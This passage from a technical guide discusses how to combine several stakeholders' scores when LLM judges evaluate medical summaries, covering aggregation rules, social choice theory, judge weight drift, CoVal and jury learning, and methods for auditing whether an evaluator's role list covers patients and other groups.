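| Mean, equal weights | 6.33 | 7.33 | B | Above 5 |
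| Mean, patient's weight 0.1 | 7.85 | 7.10 | A | Any |
| Product of the three scores | 144 | 392 | B | Above 5.4 |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | B | Above 7 |
| Patient can veto below 4, then mean of the other two | Vetoed | 7.00 | B | 4 or more |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A | Any |
| Median | 8 | 7 | A | Any |

The minimum rule gives each summary the score of its least satisfied role. It protects the patient well here, but it ignores the other roles' scores, so a summary with scores of 10, 10 and 6 would rank below one with three 7s. It is also fragile. If a faulty patient persona gives every summary a 2, the minimum is never above 2 and provides almost no training signal. Under a mean, the same fault would remove the patient's influence, but the clinician's and researcher's scores would still rank the summaries.

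A veto's effect depends on its threshold and on who holds the veto. This patient can block a summary she rates 3, but once she rates it 4 she has no further say. Giving all nine roles on the arthritis list a veto would probably block most of the summaries the model writes early in training, and if every summary gets the same failing reward, the model can't learn which ones were better.

In a majority vote, the patient's six-point preference for B counts no more than the researcher's one-point preference for A. The patient's vote affects the result only if the clinician and researcher disagree.

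The median gives people less reason to exaggerate than the mean does. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. If she reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 6. A patient organisation that knew the developer used a mean could likewise give 0 to every summary that left out fatigue. With a median, those zeros would have no effect, but neither would the organisation's honest 2, as the table shows.

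### Judges that choose their own weights

A developer can avoid picking a rule by asking one LLM judge to consider everybody's needs and return an overall score. The judge then has to weigh the roles itself, and it may not do so consistently.

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on travel plans, where one itinerary has to suit a whole group. They expanded five real requests to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers and made a good, a middling and a poor plan for each group, 60 plans in all. They then reworded each plan in 55 ways. A rewording might discuss the travellers in a different order or turn a list into prose, but it kept all the facts, so a consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score.

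None of the three judges tested was consistent. For one plan for three travellers, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10, although Gemini always gave the same text the same score. For good and middling plans, the average variance across rewordings rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.28 with five, then fell to 1.10 with eight. For poor plans, the variance fell as groups grew, probably because those plans already scored near the bottom of the scale.

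To find out how much of this came from weighting, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini output each traveller's satisfaction and weight separately. The weights varied between rewordings, even though the travellers and their needs stayed the same. The table shows the resulting shifts in a plan's score, as a percentage of the standard deviation of its scores across rewordings.

| Travellers | Average shift | Shift at the 95th percentile |
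|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% |

In one case with five travellers, Gemini gave more weight than usual to the two whose satisfaction it had scored at 1 and 2, and less to the other three. This lowered the plan's score by 0.69 points.

Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores, and the judge's errors in estimating satisfaction mattered much more. The percentages also compare versions of the same plan, so they don't show how often drift would reverse the ranking of two different plans.

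### The variance formula

Zheng and colleagues model the judge's score as a weighted sum in which everything is slightly wrong. Let wᵢ be the intended weight of role i and uᵢ its true satisfaction. The judge misjudges the satisfaction by δᵢ and the weight by ηᵢ, and ε is any leftover noise. If these three kinds of error average zero and are independent of one another, and the δᵢ are independent across roles, then:

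variance of the score = Σ wᵢ²·Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢ·uᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)·Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε)

In words, the variance comes from misjudged satisfaction, drifting weights, the interaction between them, and the leftover noise. If there are n roles, and every role's weight drifts by a similar amount while the total stays at 1, the part due to drifting weights becomes

n² / (n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of satisfaction across the roles)

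If everyone is equally satisfied, this is zero, because changing the weights doesn't change the score. The more the roles disagree about an answer, the more the drift matters. Suppose the three weights in the arthritis example each drift with a standard deviation of 0.05. The drift alone then gives A's score a standard deviation of about 0.33 points and B's about 0.05, so the score is less reliable for A, the summary the roles disagree about.

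The factor n²/(n − 1) rises from 4 with two roles to about 9 with eight. More roles don't necessarily add noise, though, because each role's weight gets smaller as more roles share the total, and the drift in each weight may shrink too.

Fixing the weights sets every ηᵢ to zero, which removes the drift and the interaction but leaves the errors in estimating satisfaction.

### Fixing the weights in advance

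DecompR, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, separates the two jobs. It sets the weights from the travellers' requests before the judge sees any plan, and the judge then rates each traveller's satisfaction individually. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight, on the theory that they have the most to lose from a shared plan. In an invented example, a traveller with four strict requirements gets a weight of 0.67 and one with none gets 0.09. A plan that serves the demanding traveller badly then scores 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.72 under equal weights.

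That seems fair to someone who uses a wheelchair, but it also rewards anyone who makes many demands. If the arthritis developer used the same formula, it would probably give more weight to the patient who needs an interpreter, but also to any role whose representative described every preference as a strict requirement.

When Zheng and colleagues recalculated Gemini's scores for groups of eight travellers, the variance fell from 0.96 with drifting weights to 0.75 with DecompR's. Equal weights did slightly better, at 0.72. For groups of five, DecompR's weights made no difference. The gain in stability therefore seems to come from keeping the weights constant, whatever their values, and the argument for DecompR's particular weights has to be based on fairness.

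They also trained a travel planner on different kinds of score. Training on DecompR raised measures of the group's benefit from 6.17 to 7.07 and of fairness from 48.1 to 49.8. Training on a single overall score raised the benefit to 6.50 but lowered fairness to 46.4. These results are encouraging, but DecompR also assesses each traveller separately and checks facts with software tools, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the fixed weights. The study covers only travel, and nobody has shown the same results for medical summaries.

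Fixing the weights makes somebody responsible for them. A developer could instead make the score more stable by averaging many calls to the judge, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, the average would reflect the judge's typical weights, which nobody chose. If a developer sets the patient's weight to 0.15, a patient organisation can ask why, and the developer can't answer that the model decided. Some developers may prefer to leave the weights unstated for this reason. No experiment can prove that 0.15 is too low, because choosing a weight means judging whose needs matter more. It therefore makes sense for the people with authority over the role list to set the weights too.

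### CoVal and the crowd's criteria

OpenAI's CoVal combines perspectives earlier, when many people's criteria become one rubric. For each prompt, participants in the collective alignment study rated six ready-made criteria, plus any they added, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig and colleagues used language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant entries, which left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, about 15 per prompt.

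They released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = (average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The answer's score is its total divided by the highest possible total. Because of the fourth root, a criterion with 16 raters counts only twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average.

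This rule has some odd effects. Suppose 16 people rate a ready-made criterion on fatigue. One patient gives it 10 and the other 15 people give it 1. Its average is about 1.6, so it is worth 3.1 points. If the patient had written the criterion herself, nobody else would have seen it, and it would be worth 10. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and the other eight rate it −10, it is worth nothing, the same as if nobody cared about it.

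CoVal-core is much shorter. A language model, with human review, rewrites the criteria so that all have positive weight, merges those that overlap, and selects up to four highly rated ones that are compatible with each other. About 95% of prompts have four. An answer's score is the share of the selected criteria that it meets.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants. Their example of a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal shows how this can happen. The full version has one criterion for including Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version has neither criterion, and it is more coherent partly because this removes the disagreement.

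To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each ranked three answers per prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and one rewritten to be generally better.

| Comparison | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters prefer the higher-scoring answer | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
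| Order matches the crowd's average ranking, new answers | 75% | 76% |
| Order matches the crowd's average ranking, original answers | 61% | 58% |

Chance would give 50% in each row, so the scores predict preferences moderately well, and they do better when the gap between two answers is large. Agreement with individuals is lower than agreement with the average partly because individuals disagree, so no single ordering could match them all. Scores ranged more widely in one set of answers than in the other, which makes the last two rows hard to compare.

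The two versions were judged against the crowd's average ranking. If the core version dropped a criterion that mattered a great deal to a few people, the loss would hardly affect the result. The near-tie therefore doesn't show that cutting 15 criteria to four loses almost nothing. Where participants are split, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results by subgroup or under alternative weightings instead of relying on one definitive ranking.

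### Choosing a jury

An older method lets the person who uses a classifier decide whose judgements count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Jury Learning* (2022) to detect toxic comments. They started with a dataset of 107,620 comments, each with five ratings, from a total of 17,280 people. Their model learns to predict how each individual would rate a new comment, whereas standard training would merge the five ratings into one label.

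The user then fills 12 seats, for example with six women and six men. Software draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The user can vary the jury by topic, such as by including more women for comments about women's rights. The software can also find the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict.

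With the arthritis scores, a jury of two patients, five clinicians and five researchers would choose summary A. Replacing one clinician or researcher with a third patient would change the choice to B. Seats are weights, but they are easier to argue about. Most people could form an opinion on whether patients should have three of the 12 seats, while a weight of 0.25 means little to anyone outside the project.

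On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier was least accurate. For Black raters, jury learning reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. On average, the 16 moderators whose juries they could analyse chose 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition affects its verdicts, though not that the new verdicts were better. The jurors are simulations of people who were once paid to rate some comments. Those people never see the new comment, and they can't object to how the moderator uses the votes attributed to them.

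### The case for social choice theory

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it because developers already combine preferences, often in opaque or flawed ways. In their example, 23 people rank three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
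|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three rules that treat the voters equally each pick a different winner here. A *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. *Instant runoff* eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Because these preferences form a circle, the rule drops the narrowest win, X over Y, and Y comes first.

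A cleverer rule can't entirely avoid such conflicts. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

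The usual response is to give up the last condition. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a developer who uses numerical scores can avoid it, but only by assuming that a patient's score of 2 means the same as a clinician's score of 2.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have learned since. Under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, so developers who never thought about voting rules have been using something close to one for years. A Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Many developers also reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training, which introduces a different rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B,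 the training data then omits the preferences of the other 40.

Borda counts are also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose five of nine raters prefer summary A to summary B. The developer then adds summary C, a slightly worse copy of B that everybody ranks just below it. Five people now rank them A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. B wins by 13 points to 10, although most people still prefer A. This matters in practice because language models often write several versions of much the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

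A developer who wants a fairer rule may need better data, because if each rater compares only one pair of answers, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one evenly split between two strong opinions. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart.

Conitzer and colleagues propose combining raters' judgments in a separate step of training. Several people would rank the same answers, and a named rule would merge their rankings before the developer trained the reward model. They leave open which rule is best and whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply, since some raters may know more than others. Their proposal would at least let outsiders see the rule and argue about it.

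Some researchers would have a language model mediate between the roles instead. *Fair Agents*, by Forster, Müllner and colleagues, cites a comparison in which mediation could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to maximise overall benefit. But the comparison covered only one voting rule, and using a language model as mediator may bring back the drifting weights.

People can also settle some conflicts by talking. The tool that Chiang and colleagues built lets a team propose changes to a rubric, see which verdicts would change, and discuss the proposal before adopting it. The clinician dislikes B because it leaves out statistics, and the patient dislikes A because it leaves out fatigue. Any voting rule can only choose between A and B, but a conversation might lead them both to ask for a summary that includes the statistics and the fatigue results.

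### One score or several

In testing, the developer doesn't have to combine the roles' scores. A hospital learns much more from Summary A's scores of 9, 8 and 2 than from their mean of 6.33, which could also come from scores of 6, 6 and 7. But the hospital then has to combine the scores itself, and it may look only at the clinician's column. Separate scores show the conflict to whoever reads them, but they don't give the patient any say in how those readers resolve it.

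Standard training needs one number per answer, but a developer can train several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that fit a separate reward model to each segment of the population, and the developer could then offer each reader the version that suits them. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who split up for dinner because they can't agree on a restaurant. A doctor could get a dense summary full of statistics, and a patient using the public app could get a plain one.

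This doesn't help the patient whose doctor reads the summary for her. She can't choose her own version, because she depends on what the doctor's version includes. When one text must serve people with different needs, the developer has to weigh those needs against each other.

For the arthritis evaluator, a mean with fixed weights seems a reasonable rule for training, as long as the patient roles together have enough weight to change some results. The developer could add a heavy penalty for clear failures, such as a wrong effect size or a missing result on fatigue, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for them. After every round of training, the developer should also check each role's scores separately, because a new version of the model can raise the mean by pleasing clinicians and researchers more while serving patients worse.

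## Auditing coverage

An evaluator covers a perspective if the perspective is on the role list, whoever fills the role judges as people with that perspective would, and the role can affect the score. Each condition can fail separately, so an audit needs a test for each. For example, a simulated patient might predict patients' ratings almost perfectly but have a weight of only 0.1 in the final score. Another might have enough weight but judge like a clinician.

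| Question | Test | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Are the right roles listed? | Have other people make a list independently, and measure the overlap | That nobody is missing from both lists |
| Does each filled role judge as its members do? | Compare its judgements with new ratings from members | That it would match members who gave no ratings |
| Does each role affect the result? | Remove the role and count the rankings that change | That its members would want those changes |

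The list is the hardest part to audit, because the auditor is looking for roles that nobody has written down.

### Comparing independent lists

The simplest way to check a role list is to have a second team write its own. The auditor tells this team what the summariser does and who depends on its summaries, but doesn't show it the developer's list. The team should also start from different contacts and documents, or it will probably miss the same people. For the arthritis evaluator, a patient organisation would be a good choice because it knows people the hospital's staff have never met.

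The developer then has to explain every role that appears on only one list. Some differences will just be wording, so it's better to compare what people in each role want than what the roles are called. A role that the developer considered and rejected for a stated reason is less worrying than one it never thought of.

### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Interviewers have a similar problem when they decide how many people to talk to. They usually aim for *saturation*, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing new. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turn this into a calculation. The researcher counts the distinct themes in a first batch of interviews, called the base, then counts the new themes in each later run of two or three interviews:

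new information = (new themes in the run) / (themes in the base) × 100%

The researcher can stop interviewing when the proportion of new codes falls to 5% or, on a stricter rule, to zero. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of student placements in aged care homes, the number of new codes fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth.

A developer can apply the same rule to roles, using sources instead of interviews. If the base contains fewer than 20 roles, even one new role is more than 5% of the base, so the two thresholds are equivalent.

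The search for arthritis roles shows how the rule can end a search too early. The developer found six of the nine roles it kept by tracing outwards from the obvious ones. Alexander's slots and Cochrane's ten groups then added none of the other three. With a base of one source and a run of two, the developer would have stopped there and missed the specialist nurse, the systematic reviewer and the patient who needs an interpreter. Guest and colleagues tested bases of four to six interviews, which make such an early stop less likely.

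Even a long search can easily miss rare perspectives, just as a random panel can. Six randomly chosen interviewees are almost certain to reveal a role that 55% of people would mention. But if only one person in 20 would mention the patient who needs an interpreter, 12 interviews would miss her 54% of the time. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* likewise notes that small samples retrieve only the most prevalent themes.

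*Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data* (Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault, 2020) checks an earlier claim of saturation. Other researchers had interviewed 12 nurses about caring for patients with a bowel infection, found 67 themes, and concluded they had reached saturation. Fofana and colleagues used the themes in the first nine interviews to predict those in the last three, and explained 51% of the variation. They considered this good enough to support saturation "at least on main themes". That conclusion is sensible for a study of nurses' work, but an auditor of a role list is mostly concerned with the minor themes.

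A steady average score is also poor evidence that a panel of evaluators has found every problem, so it is not a good reason to stop searching. In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) had 32 simulated judges, each with its own personality and level of expertise, hold conversations with AI models and record any problems. With eight judges, the reliability of the panel's average score had reached 82% of its level with all 32, but the panel had found only 42% of the distinct problems. Nobody checked whether all the recorded problems were genuine.

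### Estimating how many roles are missing

Saturation gives a reason to stop, but no estimate of how much remains. An auditor can estimate that with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first sample probably contained about half of the population. In general, if the samples contain n₁ and n₂ animals, with m in both, the population is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m.

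This can be badly off in small samples and fails completely if m is zero. Chapman's version avoids the division by zero:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Role lists serve as the samples. MAJ-Eval's two medical lists have four and six roles and share two names, so the estimate is 5 × 7 / 3 − 1, or about 10.7. If the evidence synthesis researchers and the medical review experts count as one role, the overlap rises to three and the estimate drops to 5 × 7 / 4 − 1 = 7.75.

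| | Shared roles | Distinct roles found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching exact names | 2 | 8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Merging the two similar roles | 3 | 7 | 7.75 | 0.75 |

This estimate is only an illustration, and Chen and colleagues did not make one. One decision about wording removes most of the estimated missing roles, and with lists this short the standard error of the first estimate is about 2.8 roles. The estimate is also probably too low, because Chapman's formula assumes independent searches. Both models worked from the same papers and task description, which makes their lists overlap more. Neither list names patients, and no calculation from the overlap could reveal that omission.

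Software engineers have tested the method in a similar setting. Several inspectors read the same document for defects, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects remain. *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates this use to 1992.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each and compared six estimators of the total. Chapman's estimator performed best overall but generally underestimated the total. In one of the 48 scenarios, two equally capable inspectors each have a 72% chance of spotting each of the 10 easy defects, but only an 8% chance of spotting each of the 20 hard ones. Together they find about 12 defects on average, and the median estimate of the total is 14. The inspectors would think they had nearly finished when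 about 18 defects remained, almost all of them hard. Role lists can have the same problem, because doctors are easy to identify but patients who need interpreters are easy to miss.

Tests on actual inspections support the same conclusion. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) combined inspectors' findings on eight requirements documents to form teams of different sizes. The methods usually underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* and attribute them to assumptions that software development does not fully meet.

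Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k sources, it is

estimated total = roles found + (k − 1) / k × (roles that only one source found)

The developer's nine arthritis roles came from six sources, if the two MAJ-Eval lists count as one, and four of the roles each appeared in only one source. The estimated total is therefore 9 + 5/6 × 4, or about 12.3, which suggests that about three roles are missing.

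The figure of three is only a rough estimate. Researchers who use capture-recapture to estimate how many articles a systematic review has missed get different answers from different models. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127. But an auditor mainly needs to decide whether to search again. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's estimator, despite its errors, led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. Because the errors are mostly underestimates, a high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only a weak reason to stop.

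### Comparing a role with its members

To test whether a role's ratings match its members' ratings, the auditor needs *held-out* ratings, which the developer did not use to write the persona, train the model or choose the judge. Members of the role rate a fresh set of summaries, the persona or proxy rates the same ones, and the auditor compares the ratings. If the members who respond differ from the group as a whole, the auditor can reweight their ratings with the doubly robust method. For a reward model, Elle's alignment measure can serve the same purpose.

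Checking whether an evaluator represents a group requires ratings from that group. Scores from MAJ-Eval's simulated "public health consumers" had a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings of overall quality, about the same as the 0.36 for its "clinicians". But the human ratings came from medical experts, so the 0.35 measures only how closely the simulated consumers agree with experts.

The auditor also has to decide how much agreement to expect, since members disagree with each other. Jung and Na compared their simulated judges with 43 people who had rated conversations with the same AI model. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person and a simulated judge differed by 0.188 on average, and two people by 0.201. To test whether these averages were equivalent, the researchers decided that a gap of up to 0.05 between them would be acceptable, then checked that the 90% confidence interval for the gap, −0.038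 to 0.012, was inside that range. They did not rely on the lack of a significant difference, because a small study can fail to detect a large one.

An auditor could copy this procedure, but a judge can pass it without representing anybody in particular. If ratings follow a bell curve, a judge that always gave the average human score would differ from a random person, on average, by only about 70% as much as two random people differ from each other. That is better than the simulated judges did. Jung and Na also compared the panel with people in general, so the result doesn't show that their simulated retired nurse judges as retired nurses do.

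The auditor should report each subgroup's results with a confidence interval and the number of participants. If nobody from a subgroup took part, the report should include a blank row for it. Otherwise, readers will assume that the overall figure applies to everyone.

### Removing one role at a time

To measure a role's influence, the auditor scores a large set of summaries with every role included, then removes one role, rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, and scores the summaries again. The role's influence is the share of summary pairs whose order changes. For the two arthritis summaries from earlier, with equal weights, removing the patient changes the winner from B to A, while B still wins if the clinician or the researcher is removed instead.

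Removing roles only one at a time can hide their influence if two of them give similar scores. If a family carer is added who gives the same scores as the patient, 2 for A and 8 for B, then B now wins by 7.5 to 5.25. B still wins if the auditor removes either the patient or the carer, so neither seems to have any influence, but A wins if the auditor removes both. The auditor should therefore also remove groups of similar roles together.

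Some rankings will change even if the auditor removes nothing, because LLM judges don't always give the same text the same score. So the auditor needs to rerun the full evaluator and count those changes too. If rerunning it reverses 3% of pairs and removing the pharmacist also reverses 3%, there is no evidence that the pharmacist affects the rankings.

The choice of summaries matters just as much. If every summary in the test reports the results on fatigue, a patient role that puts most weight on fatigue will seem to have no influence. The auditor should include pairs of summaries that describe the same trial and differ in only one respect, such as whether they report the results on fatigue.

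A role's influence on rankings is useful only if the role is also faithful to its members' preferences, since a role that scored summaries at random would change many rankings too. To check faithfulness, the auditor can show members some of the pairs whose order the role changed and ask which summary they prefer.

### PersonaMatrix and the Diversity-Coverage Index

A role can't change a ranking unless it judges differently from the others. *PersonaMatrix* (Pang, Berijanian et al., 2025) introduced a way to measure such differences and tried it on summaries of 25 American civil rights cases. It used six personas: a litigator, a legal educator, a journalist, a member of the public looking for legal help, an academic researcher and a policy advocate.

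Legal experts wrote the 25 original summaries. A language model rewrote each one in four steps along three scales: from detailed to concise, from technical to accessible, and from a focus on procedure to a human story. Software checked that each step had fewer words, a lower reading grade or fewer procedural terms than the one before. This produced 300 new summaries.

GPT-5-mini then wrote a rubric for each persona, based on little more than the persona's name and a sentence about how that persona would use a summary. The same model scored every summary against each rubric three times and was not shown which step the summary came from. For each case and scale, the researchers recorded which of the five versions each persona scored highest. They did the same for two generic judges with no persona.

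The *Diversity-Coverage Index* (DCI) combines two measures. On each scale,

DCI = λ·I + (1 − λ)·D

where λ is 0.5, and the overall index is the average over the three scales. I measures how well one can predict the preferred version from the persona:

I = 2 × [H(q) − average of H(pₐ)] / [H(P) + H(q)]

Here pₐ is the distribution of persona a's preferred versions over the 25 cases, and q is the average of these distributions. H is entropy, which is zero if all the choices are the same and grows as they spread out. H(P) is the entropy of the personas themselves. I is high if each persona is consistent from case to case but the personas differ from one another.

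D measures how far the personas are from a generic judge whose preferred versions have the distribution b:

D = ½ × [average JSD(pₐ, b) + average W(pₐ, b) / (K − 1)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, W is the Wasserstein distance, and K is the number of versions, here five. As in Elle's alignment measure, only W reflects how many steps apart the preferences are.

In a small example, a clinician and a generic judge always prefer a dense summary, while a patient always prefers a plain one. The role perfectly predicts the preference, so I is 1. The clinician matches the generic judge and the patient differs from it as much as possible, so D is 0.5. The index is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the patient also preferred the dense summary, the index would be 0.

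In the experiment, most personas preferred moderately concise summaries to the full originals. The journalist and the member of the public leaned towards more accessible language than the legal personas did, but no persona favoured the simplest version. Pang and colleagues report four statistically significant differences from the generic judges. In the strongest (p = 0.001), the journalist preferred a different balance of procedure and story. However, six personas, three scales and two generic judges allow 36 comparisons, so one or two would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, and they call the statistical evidence "illustrative and fragile".

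They also tested whether the differences were just noise. They randomly shuffled the persona labels in a given share of the cases, so that the litigator's preference might be recorded as the journalist's, and repeated this 2,000 times for each share. As they shuffled more cases, the index fell almost steadily, with a small rise near the end that they attribute to similar personas landing under the same label again. The fall was slower on the accessibility scale, where several rubrics rewarded similar language.

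The shuffling test is good evidence that each persona has fairly consistent preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences are right, because a persona that is wrong in the same way every time also passes. The index would also still be 0.75 if the clinician and patient in the small example swapped preferences in every case, because the formula doesn't depend on which persona has which preference.

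A developer shouldn't try to maximise the index either. If real patients and clinicians mostly agree about a set of summaries, faithful roles will have a low index and caricatures a higher one.

Pang and colleagues define the index as "independent of the human validity of the evaluation", and say that human participation is essential to establish whether the personas' judgements are useful. Language models rewrote the summaries, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, with no stakeholders involved. The index therefore can't show that the six personas were the right ones. None of them represents the people whose cases the summaries describe, for example, though a former prisoner might care a great deal about how a summary portrays him.

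When Jung and Na replaced their 32 personas with 32 identical judges that had no persona, they got nearly the same curves for reliability and for the number of problems found. An auditor could also run a similar control, comparing the developer's evaluator with one that has the same number of judges but no roles. If the two rank summaries in the same way, the roles add very little.

### Who should audit, and what they need to see

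The developer can and should run most of these tests during development. But it can't supply the independent list, and it has an interest in choosing flattering summaries and raters. A patient organisation is better placed to check the list, and a statistician with no stake in the product could run the other tests. If the developer pays them, it should agree beforehand that they can publish the results.

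The access they need depends on the test:

- **For the list:** the full list of roles the developer considered, its reasons for dropping any, the people and documents it consulted, and the task description it gave to any language model.
- **For fidelity:** each role's scores on summaries that the auditor chooses, and enough information about the people behind the role to avoid testing it on the same ones.
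- **For influence:** the separate scores, the weights and the aggregation rule. If one LLM judge considers all the roles in a single prompt, the auditor has to be able to edit the prompt and run it again.

An outsider who can see only final scores can still test whether a concern such as fatigue affects them. She can submit many pairs of summaries that are identical except for a sentence about fatigue. If the scores within the pairs hardly differ, fatigue has little influence on them, whatever the developer has written about patients.

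### Passing the audit while leaving people out

A developer could pass all three tests and still leave out a group, most easily by defining roles broadly. Merging two similar roles cut the MAJ-Eval estimate of missing roles from 2.7 to 0.75. If the arthritis developer merged all its patients into one role, almost any second list would include "patients", and the lists would appear to overlap very well even though the patient who needs an interpreter no longer had a separate role.

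The fidelity test might miss a patient who doesn't read English comfortably. If 95 of 100 raters do, a persona can match the average very well and be useless for the other five. The influence test would show that "patients" affect the rankings, but this would be true only of the patients the persona resembles. This can happen without bad faith, since a developer with a small budget would probably recruit the patients who are easiest to reach.

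A panel can pass a test of agreement with human raters and still not cover everyone. Jung and Na's panel met their standard for agreement, but they acknowledge that it had no personas with disabilities and none over 70. They advise against using such panels to replace human testing of products for vulnerable people.

The best protection is to let the auditor choose the subgroups. Before seeing any results, a patient organisation could name five kinds of patient it worries about, and the developer would have to report on each.

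### An audit of the arthritis evaluator

Suppose the developer has filled eight of its nine roles and left the ninth, the patient who needs an interpreter, visibly empty. It now wants to use the evaluator to train summarisers for hospitals. (All the results below are invented.)

A patient organisation makes its own list of six roles without seeing the developer's, and four match. The other two are a patient who is planning a pregnancy, since some arthritis drugs can harm a fetus, and a patient who stopped a drug because of its side effects. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 10 × 7 / 5 − 1 = 13 roles, compared with the 11 found so far. The auditor recommends another search, starting with clinics that neither team has contacted.

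The fidelity test uses 100 patients whose doctors read the summaries for them. Each patient chooses between two summaries that the auditor has picked, and the auditor counts how often the simulated patient makes the same choice.

| Patients | Number | Same choice as the persona | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed | 80 | 83% | 73% to 89% |
| Long-term | 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
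| All | 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |

The persona may do no better than chance for long-term patients, even though the overall figure looks respectable. A sample of 20 is too small to show how badly it performs, but it is enough to justify recruiting more long-term patients and using their own ratings in the meantime.

To test influence, the auditor removes roles and rescores 500 pairs of summaries.

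| Removed | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain rerun) | 15 |
| Prescribing doctor | 70 |
| Pharmacist | 14 |
| Patient who reads the summary | 24 |
| Patient whose doctor reads it | 22 |
| Both of these patients | 95 |

The two patient roles have little effect separately but a large one together, so each seems to substitute for the other. The auditor shows 40 of the 95 pairs to real patients, and in 31 of those 40 the patients prefer the summary that won when the patient roles were included.

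Removing the pharmacist changes the results no more than rerunning the evaluator does. Before attributing this to the pharmacist's weight, the auditor checks the summaries and finds that hardly any pairs differ in what they say about interactions with other drugs, which pharmacists care about most. The auditor adds 100 pairs that do differ in this way. Removing the pharmacist changes the results for 21 of them, while simply rerunning the evaluator changes three.

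The developer could reasonably start using the evaluator to train a model to write summaries for doctors while it fixes the long-term patient role and considers the two new roles. But it does not yet have grounds to tell a hospital that the evaluator represents patients who need an interpreter.

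## Recording, revising and contesting the list

After the audit, the arthritis developer has eight filled roles, one empty role, two more that a patient organisation has proposed, and a persona that judges badly on behalf of long-term patients. If these facts exist only in emails, the developer will lose them when the people who wrote them leave. It makes sense to keep the role list as a *controlled document*, with numbered versions, a named owner and a rule about who may change it. Anyone who sees a score can then check which version of the list was used.

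### One entry in full

Each role gets its own entry. After the audit, the entry for the patient whose doctor reads the summary might look like this. (The details are invented.)

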